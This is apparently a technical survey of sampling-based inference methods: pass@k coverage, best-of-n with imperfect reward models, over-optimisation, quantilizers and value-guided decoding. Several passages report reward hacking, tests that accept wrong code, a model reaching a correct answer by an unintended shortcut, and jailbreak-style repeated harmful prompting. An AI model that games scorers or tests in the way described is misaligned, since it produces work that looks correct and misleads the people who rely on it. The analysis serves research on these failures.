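Suppose an answer occurs once in 10,000 cases and the training set has 1,000 examples. The answer will be missing from the set with 90% probability. If it is missing, a model fitted to the observed frequencies gives it a probability of zero. The KL divergence is then infinite, but Cov_N is only 0.0001 for any N above 1.

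The general argument relies on the logarithm in the training objective, which is to maximize the total log-probability of the data. Underweighting an example by a factor of N lowers this total by ln N compared with the true distribution, so a model that does this on many examples cannot be the best fit. The resulting bound on Cov_N falls as the training set grows, and part of it also falls in proportion to 1/ln N. It has no separate factor for sequence length. In a simplified class of models that are linear in fixed features, the bound instead depends roughly on the number of pivotal tokens, those that are hard to predict from the preceding text, while the KL divergence can grow in proportion to length.

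The theorem assumes that the model family contains the data distribution and that training finds the exact best fit. Ordinary stochastic gradient descent, which updates the model after each example, can lose this advantage because its coverage in the simplified class can worsen in proportion to length. Normalising the size of the updates removes that dependence. The training data must also contain good answers. If 10% of the data's answers to a task are correct, the coverage gap on the task can be ten times the gap on the data.

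Chen and colleagues compared the two measures by training small transformers to find paths through layered graphs. In one experiment, the examples followed one rule for choosing among valid paths in 90% of the graphs and the opposite rule in the other 10%. Working out which rule applied was too hard for the model. The KL divergence kept improving during training, but coverage improved and then worsened as the model increasingly favoured the common rule.

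A simplified calculation shows how this can happen. A model that splits its probability evenly between the two paths has a ratio of 2 on every graph. Shifting to a 90–10 split makes the ratio 10 on the rarer graphs:

| Split between the two paths | KL divergence | Cov₅ | pass@1 | pass@5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–50 | 0.69 nats | 0% | 50% | 96.9% |
| 90–10 | 0.33 nats | 10% | 82% | 94.1% |

In the experiment, too, coverage predicted pass@N better than the KL divergence when N was large. Chen and colleagues therefore suggest choosing between saved versions of a model by a tournament. They compare each version with every rival, counting the examples to which the rival assigns at least N times as much probability, and pick the version whose highest count against any rival is smallest. In the graph task, the tournament selected better versions for repeated sampling than KL divergence did.

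A second experiment varied the number of intermediate layers from 8 to 24. The final KL divergence grew in proportion to path length, but coverage did not change. About 5% of the graphs followed a rule that the model could not learn. Longer paths raised the divergence by giving the model more chances to make mistakes on those graphs, but they did not change the proportion of such graphs.

### Coverage per step and per answer

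Step-wise methods can work with much weaker coverage of whole answers. Suppose that at each of H steps the base model chooses between two equally likely tokens, and only one complete sequence is correct. The target always takes the right token, so the ratio of target to base probability is 2 at each step and 2ᴴ for the whole answer. For H = 20, sampling whole answers takes about a million attempts on average. A method that can identify the right token at each step needs an average of two draws per step, or 40 tokens in total.

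*Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty et al., 2025) describes this gap with two coefficients: the largest ratio for a whole answer and the largest ratio at any single step. Rejection sampling of whole answers, which accepts each answer with probability proportional to its score, needs compute that grows with the whole-answer coefficient. If exact values are available, sampling one step at a time needs compute that grows with the per-step coefficient times the number of steps, H. This exponential reduction in compute depends on the exact values, and errors in estimated values can build up over many steps.

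Rohatgi and colleagues also state that the per-step coefficient is never the larger of the two, but the two-step example contradicts this:

| Correct answer | Ratio at the first step | Ratio at the second step | Ratio for the whole answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A2 | 0.333/0.6 = 0.56 | 1/0.3 = 3.33 | 1.85 |
| B1 | 0.667/0.4 = 1.67 | 1/0.9 = 1.11 | 1.85 |

The largest per-step ratio is 3.33, while the whole-answer ratio is 1.85. The target takes A less often than the base model does, so the ratio below 1 at the first step offsets the high ratio at the second. In such a short example, working by steps saves almost no tokens. Rejection sampling with exact values draws 3.5 tokens on average, compared with 3.7 for rejection sampling of whole answers.

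### Measured pass@k curves

Brown and colleagues made repeated sampling a standard experiment. They drew up to 10,000 answers per problem from models that are now old, and counted a problem as solved if at least one answer was correct. On MATH, a set of competition-style problems, Pythia-160M rose from 0.27% with one sample to 57% with 10,000. Gemma-2B rose from 0.02% to 7.1% on the programming problems of CodeContests. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software issues, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct rose from 15.9% with one attempt to 56% with 250, while the best single-attempt system of the time scored 43%. But none of the eight Pythia models solved a CodeContests problem, even with 10,000 samples, perhaps because their training data contained less code.

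Many of the curves roughly followed a power law, with −ln(pass@k) ≈ a·k⁻ᵇ for constants a and b. This is surprising because the failure rate on any one problem, (1 − p)ᵏ, falls exponentially. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, traced the power law to the spread of success rates across problems. If every problem has p = 0.5, ten samples leave 0.1% unsolved. If success rates are spread evenly from 0 to 1, with the same average, the unsolved share is 1/(k + 1), or 9.1% after ten samples. The easy problems are solved quickly, and after that the curve depends on the hardest ones.

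Schaeffer and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, the power law with exponent b appears exactly when the density of success rates near zero is proportional to pᵇ⁻¹. A small b means many problems are nearly impossible. With b = 0.5, halving the failure rate takes four times as many samples. They also explained why Llama 3 8B was an exception when it was repeatedly prompted with harmful requests, and the failure rate fell faster than any power law. The model eventually answered every request, so there was no group of requests with very low success rates to slow the decline.

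Such fits can be used to predict pass@k from a few samples, and *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) tests predictions of this kind against 10,000 samples per problem. However, *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* (Singh and Singh, 2026) proves that the success counts from n samples per problem do not in general determine pass@k for k > n, even with unlimited problems. With n = 1, for example, a benchmark on which every problem has p = 0.5 and one on which half the problems have p = 1 and half have p = 0 both give a pass@1 of 50%, but pass@2 is 75% for the first and 50% for the second.

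Singh and Singh measured the ambiguity with Brown and colleagues' data. For four pairs of model and benchmark, they calculated the range of failure rates at 1,000 samples that would fit the counts from 16 samples per problem. Depending on the pair, the highest rate in the range was between 1.5 and more than 2,600 times the lowest. With 64 samples per problem, the ranges for the two MATH pairs shrank to about 3%. Testing more problems would not have narrowed the ranges. A forecast beyond n samples per problem therefore depends on an assumption about how many problems are very hard.

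Recent curves show that coverage can change without a matching change in the compute needed to use it. *Rethinking LLM Pruning via Test-Time Scaling* (Song and Zheng, 2026) drew 2,048 answers from Qwen3.6-35B-A3B to each of the 30 problems of AIME 2026, a mathematics competition. This open model sends each token through a few of its many sub-networks, called experts. Song and Zheng then repeated the test after removing some of the experts.

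| Experts removed | Problems solved at least once, of 30 | Samples per problem to reach 90% of the original model's coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29 | 20 |
| 50% | 29 | 22 |
| 80% | 27 | 1,319 |

With 80% of the experts removed, the model still solved almost as many problems as the original, but it needed about 60 times as many tokens to reach the 90% mark. It also solved one problem that the original had not. With 30% of the experts removed, raising the length limit from about 8,000 to 16,000 tokens increased the number of problems solved from 29 to 30.

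The apparent limit on what models can solve can rise quickly as they improve. Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (October 2025) reported results on a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems. GPT-5 was given 100 more attempts at each of ten problems it had not solved before, and it solved none of them. Epoch AI estimated that the share of problems solved by all models of the time, across all runs, would level off below 70%. GPT-5.2 Pro later solved four problems in the hardest tier that no model had solved before (Epoch AI, *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*). By June 2026, Claude Fable 5 had scored about 88% on that tier in a corrected version of the benchmark (Digital Applied, 2026).

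### Lucky answers and lost diversity

A pass@k curve usually counts correct final answers, and a model can reach a correct answer by wrong reasoning. The risk of this grows with k. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 2,048 uniformly random guesses would include the right one 87% of the time. Models do not guess uniformly, and a damaged model may do worse than chance. After Song and Zheng removed 60% of Qwen3.6's layers, the model solved none of the 30 AIME problems in 512 attempts at each, while random guessing would have solved about 12. Still, they caution that a correct final answer does not show that the derivation is valid.

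Brown and colleagues checked by hand 105 reasoning chains that led Llama-3-8B-Instruct to correct answers on grade-school problems. The reasoning was sound in 96 of them. On problems that the model solved at most 10% of the time, it was sound in 11 of 15 chains, and three of the other four belonged to a problem with a wrong answer key. These results are reassuring for grade-school problems but are weak evidence about much harder ones, where correct answers are rarer and a larger share of them may be lucky. A model can also reach a correct answer through an unintended shortcut. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that the Pro version solved a problem that no model had solved before, apparently after finding a 2011 preprint that let it skip much of the intended work.

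Software tests have a similar weakness. Brown and colleagues found that 11.3% of the SWE-bench Lite problems had tests that could give different results for the same code, so some wrong solutions may pass by chance. Tests can also reject correct solutions, as happened in CodeContests, where 35 of the 122 problems that came with correct Python solutions had tests that rejected at least one of them.

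Even an accurate pass@k curve applies only to the model it was measured on. According to *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (2026), training on worked solutions typically raises pass@1 but often lowers pass@k for large k, and researchers commonly attribute the drop to less varied reasoning. The training data usually contain only one or a few solutions to each problem, so the model learns to favour those. Reinforcement learning can have the same effect, so *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) recommends reporting the whole curve, up to 256 samples, not just pass@1.

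More varied samples do not necessarily give better coverage. When Song and Zheng removed 19% of the layers of another model, GLM-4.7-Flash, its samples shared less wording, but the share that repeated themselves internally rose from 30.2% to 41.5%. When they instead removed half of the model's experts, the samples also became less alike, but internal repetition fell to 16.9%. That version kept all of the original's coverage on average, although its single-sample accuracy was about a quarter lower.

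## Choosing with an imperfect scorer

Best-of-n returns a good answer from its samples only if the scorer ranks it first. With an exact checker, extra samples can only help. But a reward model occasionally gives a bad answer too high a score, and every extra sample is another chance to draw such an answer.

Suppose that 10% of the base model's answers are good. The reward model ranks them above the rest with one exception: it gives its highest score to a particular kind of bad answer that makes up 0.1% of the output. Best-of-n then succeeds when the samples include a good answer and none of the overrated ones, which has probability 0.999ⁿ − 0.899ⁿ:

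| Samples (n) | 1 | 16 | 44 | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 10% | 80% | 95% | 90% | 37% |

The success rate peaks at 44 samples and then falls, while the average score of the returned answer keeps rising. Researchers call this over-optimisation or reward hacking. The reward model in the example misranks at most 0.2% of random pairs of answers, so it would look excellent in an ordinary test. *Whether or Where?* (2026) points out that such tests average over typical answers, whereas selection depends on the few with the highest scores.

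Drawing more samples can still improve the chosen answer when the scores contain random noise. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, considered a score that is the sum of true quality and independent noise, both normally distributed. The expected quality of an answer then rises in proportion to its score, at a rate of Var(quality)/(Var(quality) + Var(noise)). If the two variances are equal, half of any gain in score is a gain in expected quality. Quality falls with more samples only if the errors depart from this pattern, for instance if large overestimates are more common than they would be under a normal distribution.

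### Measuring over-optimisation

Human ratings are too expensive to collect for thousands of samples per question, so Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judgement. This "gold" model labelled pairs of answers, and the researchers trained smaller proxy models, of 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then ran best-of-n with a proxy and graded the chosen answers with the gold model. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the base model, the gold score changed by

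gain = d·(α − β·d)

where α and β are constants that depend on the proxy. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data up to n = 1,000 and then confirmed it up to n = 60,000.

According to the formula, the gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and falls to zero at d = α/β, where the divergence is four times as large. The gain declines slowly as n increases because divergence grows only with the logarithm of n. If the peak were at 4 nats, or about 150 samples, the gain would reach zero at 16 nats, or about 24 million samples.

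Proxies that were larger or trained on more data gave better gold scores, but those trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. A larger base model gained less from selection than a smaller one, and its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence.

Those experiments used GPT-3 models. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. They drew 8,192 answers to each of 128 test prompts and recorded the highest average gold gain at any n. As the number of training comparisons, M, rose from 600 to 300,000, this peak grew roughly in line with √ln M, which increased by only 40% over that range. For the smallest proxy, ln M fitted the results almost as well. The pattern persisted when added noise changed a third of the labels.

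Aouad and colleagues explain the slow growth with a simplified model in which answer qualities are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ. M comparisons cover at most 2M answers and give no information about any others. Picking the best of 2M answers gives an expected gain of at most σ·√(2·ln(2M)). Separately, selection with a divergence of K nats gives a gain of at most σ·√(2K). A developer should therefore let K grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons relevant to the prompt, since a larger K adds little and risks over-optimisation.

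### How many samples to draw

Huang and colleagues proved how the best n depends on the reward model's error and on coverage. Let r(y) be the true quality of an answer, from 0 to 1, and r̂(y) the reward model's score. The error is the mean squared difference over answers from the base model:

ε² = average of (r̂(y) − r(y))², for y drawn from π

Let π∗ be a distribution of good answers to compare with, and C its coverage coefficient, the average of π∗(y)/π(y) under π∗. Once n is somewhat larger than C, the expected quality of the best-of-n answer falls short of π∗ by at most a constant times

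C·ln(1/ε)/n + √(n·ε²)

The term with C accounts for the loss from drawing too few samples to find an answer as good as those from π∗. The term with √(n·ε²) accounts for the loss from relying on the scores. Best-of-n can make any answer up to n times as likely as it was under the base model, so the scores' mean squared error on the returned answers can be up to n·ε², and their mean error can be up to the square root of that.

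For C = 10 and ε = 0.01, leaving out the logarithm and the constants, the bound is:

| Samples (n) | Too few samples | Errors in the scores | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.03 | 1.03 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.32 | 0.33 |

The total is lowest, at 0.19, with about 160 samples. At n = 10 the bound guarantees nothing, because quality only ranges from 0 to 1.

With the best n, the bound is proportional to ε^(2/3), apart from a logarithm. Huang and colleagues proved that best-of-n cannot do better in general, because for any n there is a problem with good average coverage on which the shortfall is about ε^(2/3). There are also problems on which the shortfall grows like √(n·ε²). No method can guarantee a shortfall below ¼·√(C·ε²), but this limit is proportional to ε. For ε = 0.001, ε^(2/3) is 0.01, so best-of-n may lose about ten times as much as necessary, ignoring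 constants and logarithms.

Best-of-n does better when the largest value of π∗(y)/π(y) is not much above the average. This holds for answers that are simply right or wrong, where every correct answer has the same ratio, 1/p. Best-of-n is then close to optimal with roughly (1/p)·ln(1/ε) samples, but the developer still has to know when to stop sampling.

### Limiting the influence of high scores

Best-of-n has only one setting, n, which controls both how widely it searches and how much it relies on the scorer. Huang and colleagues' alternative, InferenceTimePessimism, adds a setting β for reliance on the scorer. It aims to sample from the distribution

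π(y) · max(0, (r̂(y) − λ)/β)

where λ is a constant that makes the probabilities sum to 1. Answers that score below λ get no probability, and above λ the weight rises in a straight line. The method has two stages:

1. It draws n answers, scores them and finds the λ for which their average weight is 1.
2. It goes through n draws in turn and accepts each with probability equal to its weight divided by the largest possible weight, (1 − λ)/β. It returns the first answer it accepts, or one further draw if it accepts none.

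For example, suppose four answers score 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 1, and β is 0.2. With λ = 0.4, their weights are 0, 0, 1 and 3, which average 1. The largest possible weight is 3, so the method accepts the answer that scored 0.6 with probability 1/3 and the answer that scored 1 with certainty. A smaller β concentrates the weight on the top answer.

The weight never exceeds 1 + 1/β, so the method can't make any answer more than 1 + 1/β times as likely as it was, whatever n is. Extra samples only bring the output closer to the same fixed distribution, whereas in best-of-n they raise the limit itself. Once n is large enough, roughly 1/β times a logarithm, the shortfall is at most a constant times

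√(C·ε²) + β·C + ε²/β

Setting β = ε/√C makes the three parts equal, and their total matches the limit for all methods up to a constant factor. In the example with C = 10 and ε = 0.01, β is about 0.003 and the total is 0.095, half of best-of-n's lowest value. Results that start out better than the guarantee can still get worse as n grows, but they cannot fall below it.

The target distribution for graded answers, which weights each answer by exp(r̂/β), lacks this protection. With β = 0.1, it can multiply an answer's probability by up to 22,000, compared with 11 under the straight-line rule. Rejection sampling from it can take roughly 22,000 attempts.

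The formula for β requires C and ε for the given question, which are usually unknown. Huang and colleagues instead tried a range of values of β and reported the best. The table shows the percentage change in accuracy relative to the base model, Phi-3-Mini, on GSM8K's grade-school math problems. Both methods had a budget of 8,192 samples, and the margins of error were about one point.

| Reward model | Parameters | Best-of-n | InferenceTimePessimism |
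|---|---|---|---|
| OASST | 1.4 billion | −5.6 | +0.9 |
| Gemma-RM | 2 billion | +4.1 | +5.6 |
| Llama-RM | 3 billion | +12.1 | +12.0 |
| ArmoRM | 7 billion | +13.1 | +12.4 |

The new method clearly helped with the weakest reward model, where it prevented a drop in performance, but made little difference with the two strongest. Many of the differences on two other benchmarks were within the margin of error. The comparison also favours the new method, because the researchers tuned β but not n. Best-of-n with a smaller n improved on the base model even when it used the weakest reward model.

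*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) argues that the method is too conservative in practice because it passes over unusual answers that are better. The paper proposes another pessimistic rule, caution, whose results kept improving as n grew in its experiments. Soft best-of-n, which picks at random with a preference for high scores, is simpler but less dependable. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested it with 75 candidates on models that turn images and instructions into robot actions. It helped only modestly, and no single setting was best for both safety and task success under every type of scoring error.

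### Wins instead of average quality

The case against best-of-n depends partly on how one measures success. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, argue that for chat or creative writing there may be no meaningful numerical measure of quality, only judgements that one answer is better than another. They therefore measure success by the win rate against the base model under true preferences, and the reward model's error by how often it disagrees with those preferences on random pairs of answers. By these measures, best-of-n with a well-chosen n is optimal up to a logarithmic factor.

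The two results are compatible because Huang and colleagues' hard cases depend on rare answers of very high quality, which hardly affect a win rate. A win rate also counts a disastrous answer as one loss, the same as a slightly inferior one, so it is a poor measure where a few answers could do serious harm.

Best-of-n can still over-optimise when judged by win rate. Sriraman and Block avoid this by drawing n answers and returning one at random from the highest-scoring n/M. With M = 16 and n = 1,600, the answer comes from the top 100. As n grows, the output distribution approaches that of rewind-and-repeat with a threshold that 1/M of base samples reach. The loss from scoring errors is at most about M times the reward model's error and does not grow with n. If the reward model misjudges 1% of pairs and M is 10, this part of the loss is at most about 0.1. The developer still has to choose M,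 which should be large enough for good answers to be common in the top 1/M.

### Tests and judges that accept wrong answers

Programmers often sample solutions until one passes a set of tests. A wrong solution that passes is a false positive, and a correct one that fails is a false negative. False negatives mainly cost extra samples, but false positives limit the accuracy that resampling can reach. Suppose that a sample is correct with probability p, and that the tests accept every correct solution and a fraction f of the wrong ones. A sample then passes with probability s = p + f·(1 − p). Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives the probability of returning a correct solution after n samples, which in this case is

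(p/s) · (1 − (1 − s)ⁿ)

As n grows, this approaches a ceiling of p/s, the share of passing solutions that are correct. If f is 5%, the ceiling is 69% for a problem with p = 10%, but only 17% for one with p = 1%. An exact checker has f = 0, so its ceiling is 100%.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured such ceilings on two sets of simple programming problems, HumanEval and MBPP. They selected solutions that passed the original tests, then checked them with much larger test suites. Weaker models' passing solutions were wrong more often. For several of these models, passing solutions were correct less often than a single unfiltered answer from GPT-4o, a leading model at the time, so no amount of resampling could close the gap. The wrong solutions that passed typically mishandled unusual inputs or ran too slowly on large ones.

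Accuracy on a single problem never falls with n in this model, but extra attempts can still do net harm if there is a penalty for returning a wrong solution. For Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval, Stroebl and colleagues put 58% of problems in an easy group, where 87% of samples were correct, and 42% in a hard group, where 13% were. A quarter of wrong solutions passed the tests. Suppose a correct solution scores 1, a wrong solution that passes scores −1 and returning nothing scores 0. The first attempt then adds 0.45 to the average score and the second adds 0.02, but the third subtracts 0.01. By then, most of the problems without a passing solution are hard ones, where a solution that passes is more likely to be wrong than right. In experiments on four language models with a penalty of 4 for each false positive, the best number of attempts was never above five.

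Iyengar later examined 17 models on HumanEval and found that the share of wrong solutions that pass the tests rises with ability, from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o. Iyengar describes this as a replication of Stroebl and colleagues' finding, but they compared models on a different measure, the share of passing solutions that are wrong. The first share can rise with ability while the second falls. Suppose a strong model is right 90% of the time and 31% of its wrong solutions pass, while a weak one is right 10% of the time and 1.5% of its wrong solutions pass. About 3% of the strong model's passing solutions are wrong, compared with 12% of the weak model's. Still, a developer who switches to a stronger model should measure again what share of wrong solutions pass the tests.

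Asking several language models to judge each answer may not raise the ceiling, because their mistakes overlap. Iyengar studied eight such judges on answers from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. On the mathematics benchmark MATH-500, a third of the wrong answers were each accepted by at least six of the eight judges. Replacing one judgement with a majority vote of nine raised acceptance by a relative 5% for wrong answers and 3% for correct ones, and success barely changed. On the science questions of GPQA, the majority vote accepted 25% fewer wrong answers and 7% more correct ones, and success rose by 1.2 percentage points with 4 samples and by 4.8 with 64. A majority vote raises the ceiling on a problem only if it increases the ratio of correct to wrong acceptances.

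False negatives matter more when there are few samples. On SWE-Bench Verified's software tasks, rejecting solutions that a language-model judge scored below 0.5 reduced success from 32.5% to 25.1% when the agent made only one attempt. With more attempts, a strict threshold became useful. Iyengar therefore recommends using a small trial on problems with known answers to set the number of samples, the number of judgements and the threshold. In these experiments, settings chosen this way performed within 0.8 points of the best available.

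Test suites need checking too. An audit in *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026) found 28 defects in one suite for coding agents. Of these, 24 made it reject correct work and two made it accept incorrect work. The researchers had at first blamed the model in all but one case.

### How selection limits rare harms

Selecting from a model's samples limits the risk of returning a rare bad answer, however poor the scorer is. Suppose a type of bad answer, such as a program with a hidden backdoor, has probability e under the base model. Best-of-n can return one only if it appears among the n samples, which happens with probability 1 − (1 − e)ⁿ, or at most n·e. If e is one in a million and n is 100, the risk is at most one in 10,000, even if the reward model gives backdoors its highest score. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) likewise notes that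 best-of-n can find a rare exploit only if the base model produces it often enough for the number of draws.

The limit applies to each selection separately. If direct generation would produce one backdoor on average over a million questions, the limit allows about 100. A method that selects among n candidates at each of H steps can multiply the probability of a whole answer by up to nᴴ, which is about a million for ten steps with four candidates each.

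Sampling from the top fraction has a similar limit. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the idea for AI agents in a 2016 workshop paper, before it was used with language models. Her proposed agent, called a quantilizer, ranks actions by estimated usefulness and picks at random from the top fraction q of a base distribution, such as the actions a person might take. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced the proposal, illustrates the problem it addresses with the example of an agent whose only goal is to win money on the stock market and which might cause a crash in the process.

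A quantilizer makes no action more than 1/q times as likely as it is under the base distribution. Therefore, for any nonnegative measure of harm, the expected harm is at most 1/q times that of the base distribution, even if nobody has identified the harm or included it in the score. Best-of-n has the same guarantee with n in place of 1/q. Sriraman and Block's rule approximates a quantilizer with q = 1/M, so extra samples do not weaken its guarantee.

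Both guarantees are relative to the base model, so they are of little use if it often behaves badly. If 10% of its answers are harmful and the scorer ranks them above the rest, best-of-16 returns a harmful answer 81% of the time. A quantilizer with q = 1/16 always returns one, because harmful answers fill the entire top 1/16.

Hard tasks also weaken the protection, because they require more samples. If good answers have probability p, it takes about 3/p samples to have a 95% chance of drawing one, which raises the limit on the probability of a harmful answer to 3e/p. With p = 1% and e = one in a million, the limit is 0.03%. If harmful answers are as common as good ones, the limit is above 100% and guarantees nothing.

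## Guiding each step with estimates of where it leads

Best-of-n scores an answer only once it is complete. If the base model usually goes wrong at an early step, most of the computation goes into finishing answers that have already failed. Rating partial answers and steering each step towards the ones that tend to end well can avoid this waste. This would work perfectly if the ratings were exact, but in practice they contain errors, and small errors can add up over a long answer.

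### The ideal next step

The target distribution gives a complete answer y the probability π(y)·score(y)/Z. The target's probability of starting with a partial answer s is the sum of these terms over every way of completing s. Each term contains the factor π(s). What remains is the average final score when the base model continues from s, which is the value V(s):

π∗(s) = π(s) · V(s) / Z

The same formula holds for s followed by a further step a. Dividing the second by the first removes Z and gives the target's probability for the next step:

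π∗(a | s) = π(a | s) · V(s, a) / V(s)

This rule raised B's probability from 0.4 to 0.667 in the two-step example. After A, it raises the probability of A2 from 0.3 to 1 (0.3 × 1/0.3). Because V(s) is the same for every candidate step, only the ratios between the candidates' values matter.

For graded answers, the value in this formula is the expected exp(r/β), not the expected grade. *Controlled Decoding from Language Models* (Mudgal, Lee and colleagues, 2023) instead multiplies each token's probability by exp(λ × expected grade). This rule gives the best trade-off between expected grade and KL divergence for each token separately, but not for whole answers. If correct answers in the example have grade 1, wrong ones have grade 0 and λ = 1/β = 2, the target distribution starts with B 61% of the time and the token-level rule 69%. The target distribution chooses B less often because averaging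 exponentials gives extra weight to a branch like A, which has a few good endings among many bad ones.

### Estimating values with fresh rollouts

When the base model finishes a partial answer k times and each ending is scored right or wrong, the fraction that are right estimates the partial answer's value, V, with a standard error of √(V(1−V)/k). With eight rollouts, the standard error is 0.18 when V is 0.5 and 0.11 when V is 0.9. *The Critical Horizon* (2026) points out that this formula assumes independent rollouts, but rollouts from the same starting point often follow similar paths, which makes extra ones less useful.

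Guidance depends on ratios of values, so low values are the hardest to estimate accurately enough. If a partial answer succeeds 1% of the time, eight rollouts from it will all fail in 92% of cases. The estimate is then zero, and the method drops a step that may have been the best available. Reducing the standard error to a tenth of the value would take 9,900 rollouts.

Estimating where each step leads also takes a lot of compute. A method that compares 4 candidates at each of 20 steps, with 8 rollouts per candidate, needs 4 × 8 × 20 = 640 continuations to write one answer. The continuations get shorter as the answer grows, so together they contain about as much text as 300 complete answers. With an exact checker, sampling 300 independent answers instead would give a 95% chance of finding a correct one on a question that the model gets right 1% of the time.

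There is also much less reason to use fresh rollouts to find a single answer when the checker only marks answers right or wrong. A step's estimate is above zero only if one of its rollouts has passed, and the user could return that rollout instead of searching further. Fresh rollouts make more sense with graded scores, for sampling from the target distribution, or for producing training data.

Some researchers reduce the computation by using random moves or a smaller model to finish the rollouts. *ProAct* (2026), which trains language models to play games, reports that a 4-billion-parameter model took 3 to 6 seconds to reason through a single move. It therefore estimated values with random moves, which allowed more than 1,000 rollouts in under 3 seconds in the number puzzle 2048. These estimates assume random play, so a position that is safe for a competent player may look hopeless. *Enhancing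 Language Model Reasoning with Structured Multi-Level Modeling* (2026) ranked candidate steps for training using rollouts from a small language model, fine-tuned on the same data as the larger one. The rankings were about as good as the larger model's and took much less time, but on two hard benchmarks the small model was too weak and the larger one had to produce the rollouts.

Another option is to stop each rollout early and rate the result with a learned model, as Tesauro and Galperin did in backgammon. *ReST-RL* (2025) proves that looking one step ahead in this way has lower variance than scoring complete rollouts, provided the learned ratings are right on average and no noisier than the final scores. In the two-step example, the value after one random step has a variance of 0.086, compared with 0.248 for the final score, so about a third as many draws give the same precision. More draws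 will not correct ratings that are consistently too high or too low.

### Learning to predict values

A learned predictor moves most of the computation to training. FUDGE (Yang and Klein, 2021) has the base model write many answers, scores each one, and trains a network to predict the final score from each partial answer. Identical partial answers may lead to different final scores, and the prediction with the smallest average squared error is the mean of those scores, which is the value. Mudgal and colleagues proved that, under technical conditions, this training leads to the same kind of solution as training on the exact values would.

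They also proposed a second method, which uses the fact that a value equals the weighted average of the values one token later. It trains the network to make each prediction match the weighted average of its own predictions one token later, and uses actual scores only at the end of the answer. The training texts can then come from any source, but the method needs the base model's next-token probabilities for each one.

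Recent work still uses the first approach. *KARL* (2026), which trains agents that answer questions by searching documents, uses a 4-billion-parameter model to predict the probability of success at every token. At each step the agent writes two candidates and keeps the one with the higher prediction. It repeats the whole process several times and combines the answers.

*Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering* (2026) criticizes FUDGE-style training for labeling each partial answer with the score of a single ending, when the partial answer's value is the average score over many possible endings. These labels are noisy, but the noise averages out with enough data. The paper instead trains the predictions along an answer to match its score only in aggregate, and reports that this makes training more stable. However, opposite errors at different tokens can then cancel out.

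Rollouts also contain information that a score leaves out. In *Autoregressive Modeling with Lookahead Attention*, Du, Mei and Eisner (2023) trained a network that reads several sampled continuations before it predicts the next token. On sequences derived from random logic formulas, a four-layer version predicted as well as an ordinary five-layer network. On some tasks, however, the network seemed to benefit from the extra computation without using the content of the continuations. A fair test of lookahead should therefore give the ordinary network the same amount of computation.

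### Guiding by blocks

A method can multiply next-token probabilities by predicted values directly, but this requires a prediction for every token it considers. Blocks of several tokens have too many possible combinations to list, so the method has to sample some of them.

Mudgal and colleagues' blockwise version draws K blocks, keeps the one with the highest predicted value and continues from there. It matched the reward of best-of-n over whole answers with as little as a tenth of the candidates. It can also show the user each block once it is chosen, whereas best-of-n has to finish every answer first. But repeated selection moves the output further from the base model. With K = 4, the bound on the KL divergence is 0.64 nats for a single choice and 5.1 nats for eight successive choices.

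*Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* (2026) proposes one step at a time and accepts or rejects it at random, instead of picking the top candidate. The acceptance probability depends on two scores, one for the step itself and one for the partial answer that includes it. If this probability were the exact value, the accepted steps would follow the ideal next-step distribution. In the two-step example, the method would accept A 30% of the time and B 90% of the time, so the first step would need 1.85 proposals on average. The method limits the number of proposals per step, generates several answers and takes a vote. On hard questions, where all the scores are low, it may often reach the limit, and the limit then affects which steps it takes.

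### Why greedy choices improve on the base model

The value of a partial answer is the average score it would get if the base model finished it alone, but a guided method also changes the later steps. Choosing the step with the highest exact value each time still guarantees a final score at least as high as the base model's average. The current value is a weighted average of the values one step later, so choosing the highest never lowers the value. When the answer is complete, its value is its score.

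In the two-step example, the value rises from 0.54 to 0.9 at B and then to 1 at B1. With right-or-wrong scores and exact values, greedy choices always reach a correct answer if the base model has any chance of producing one, because a score of 0 would be below the starting value. If the method compares only a random sample of candidates, the guarantee holds on average.

This is the classical rollout algorithm, which amounts to one round of policy iteration, a standard way to improve a strategy by first measuring how well it does from each position. *Most Likely Sequence Generation for n-Grams, Transformers, HMMs, and Markov Chains* (2024) uses it to search for the most likely sequence. The algorithm completes each candidate by greedy decoding and keeps the one whose complete sequence has the highest probability. In the example, greedy decoding from A gives A1 (0.24) and from B gives B1 (0.36),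 so the algorithm picks B and finds the most likely answer, which greedy decoding alone misses. This takes much more computation than greedy decoding but far less than checking every sequence.

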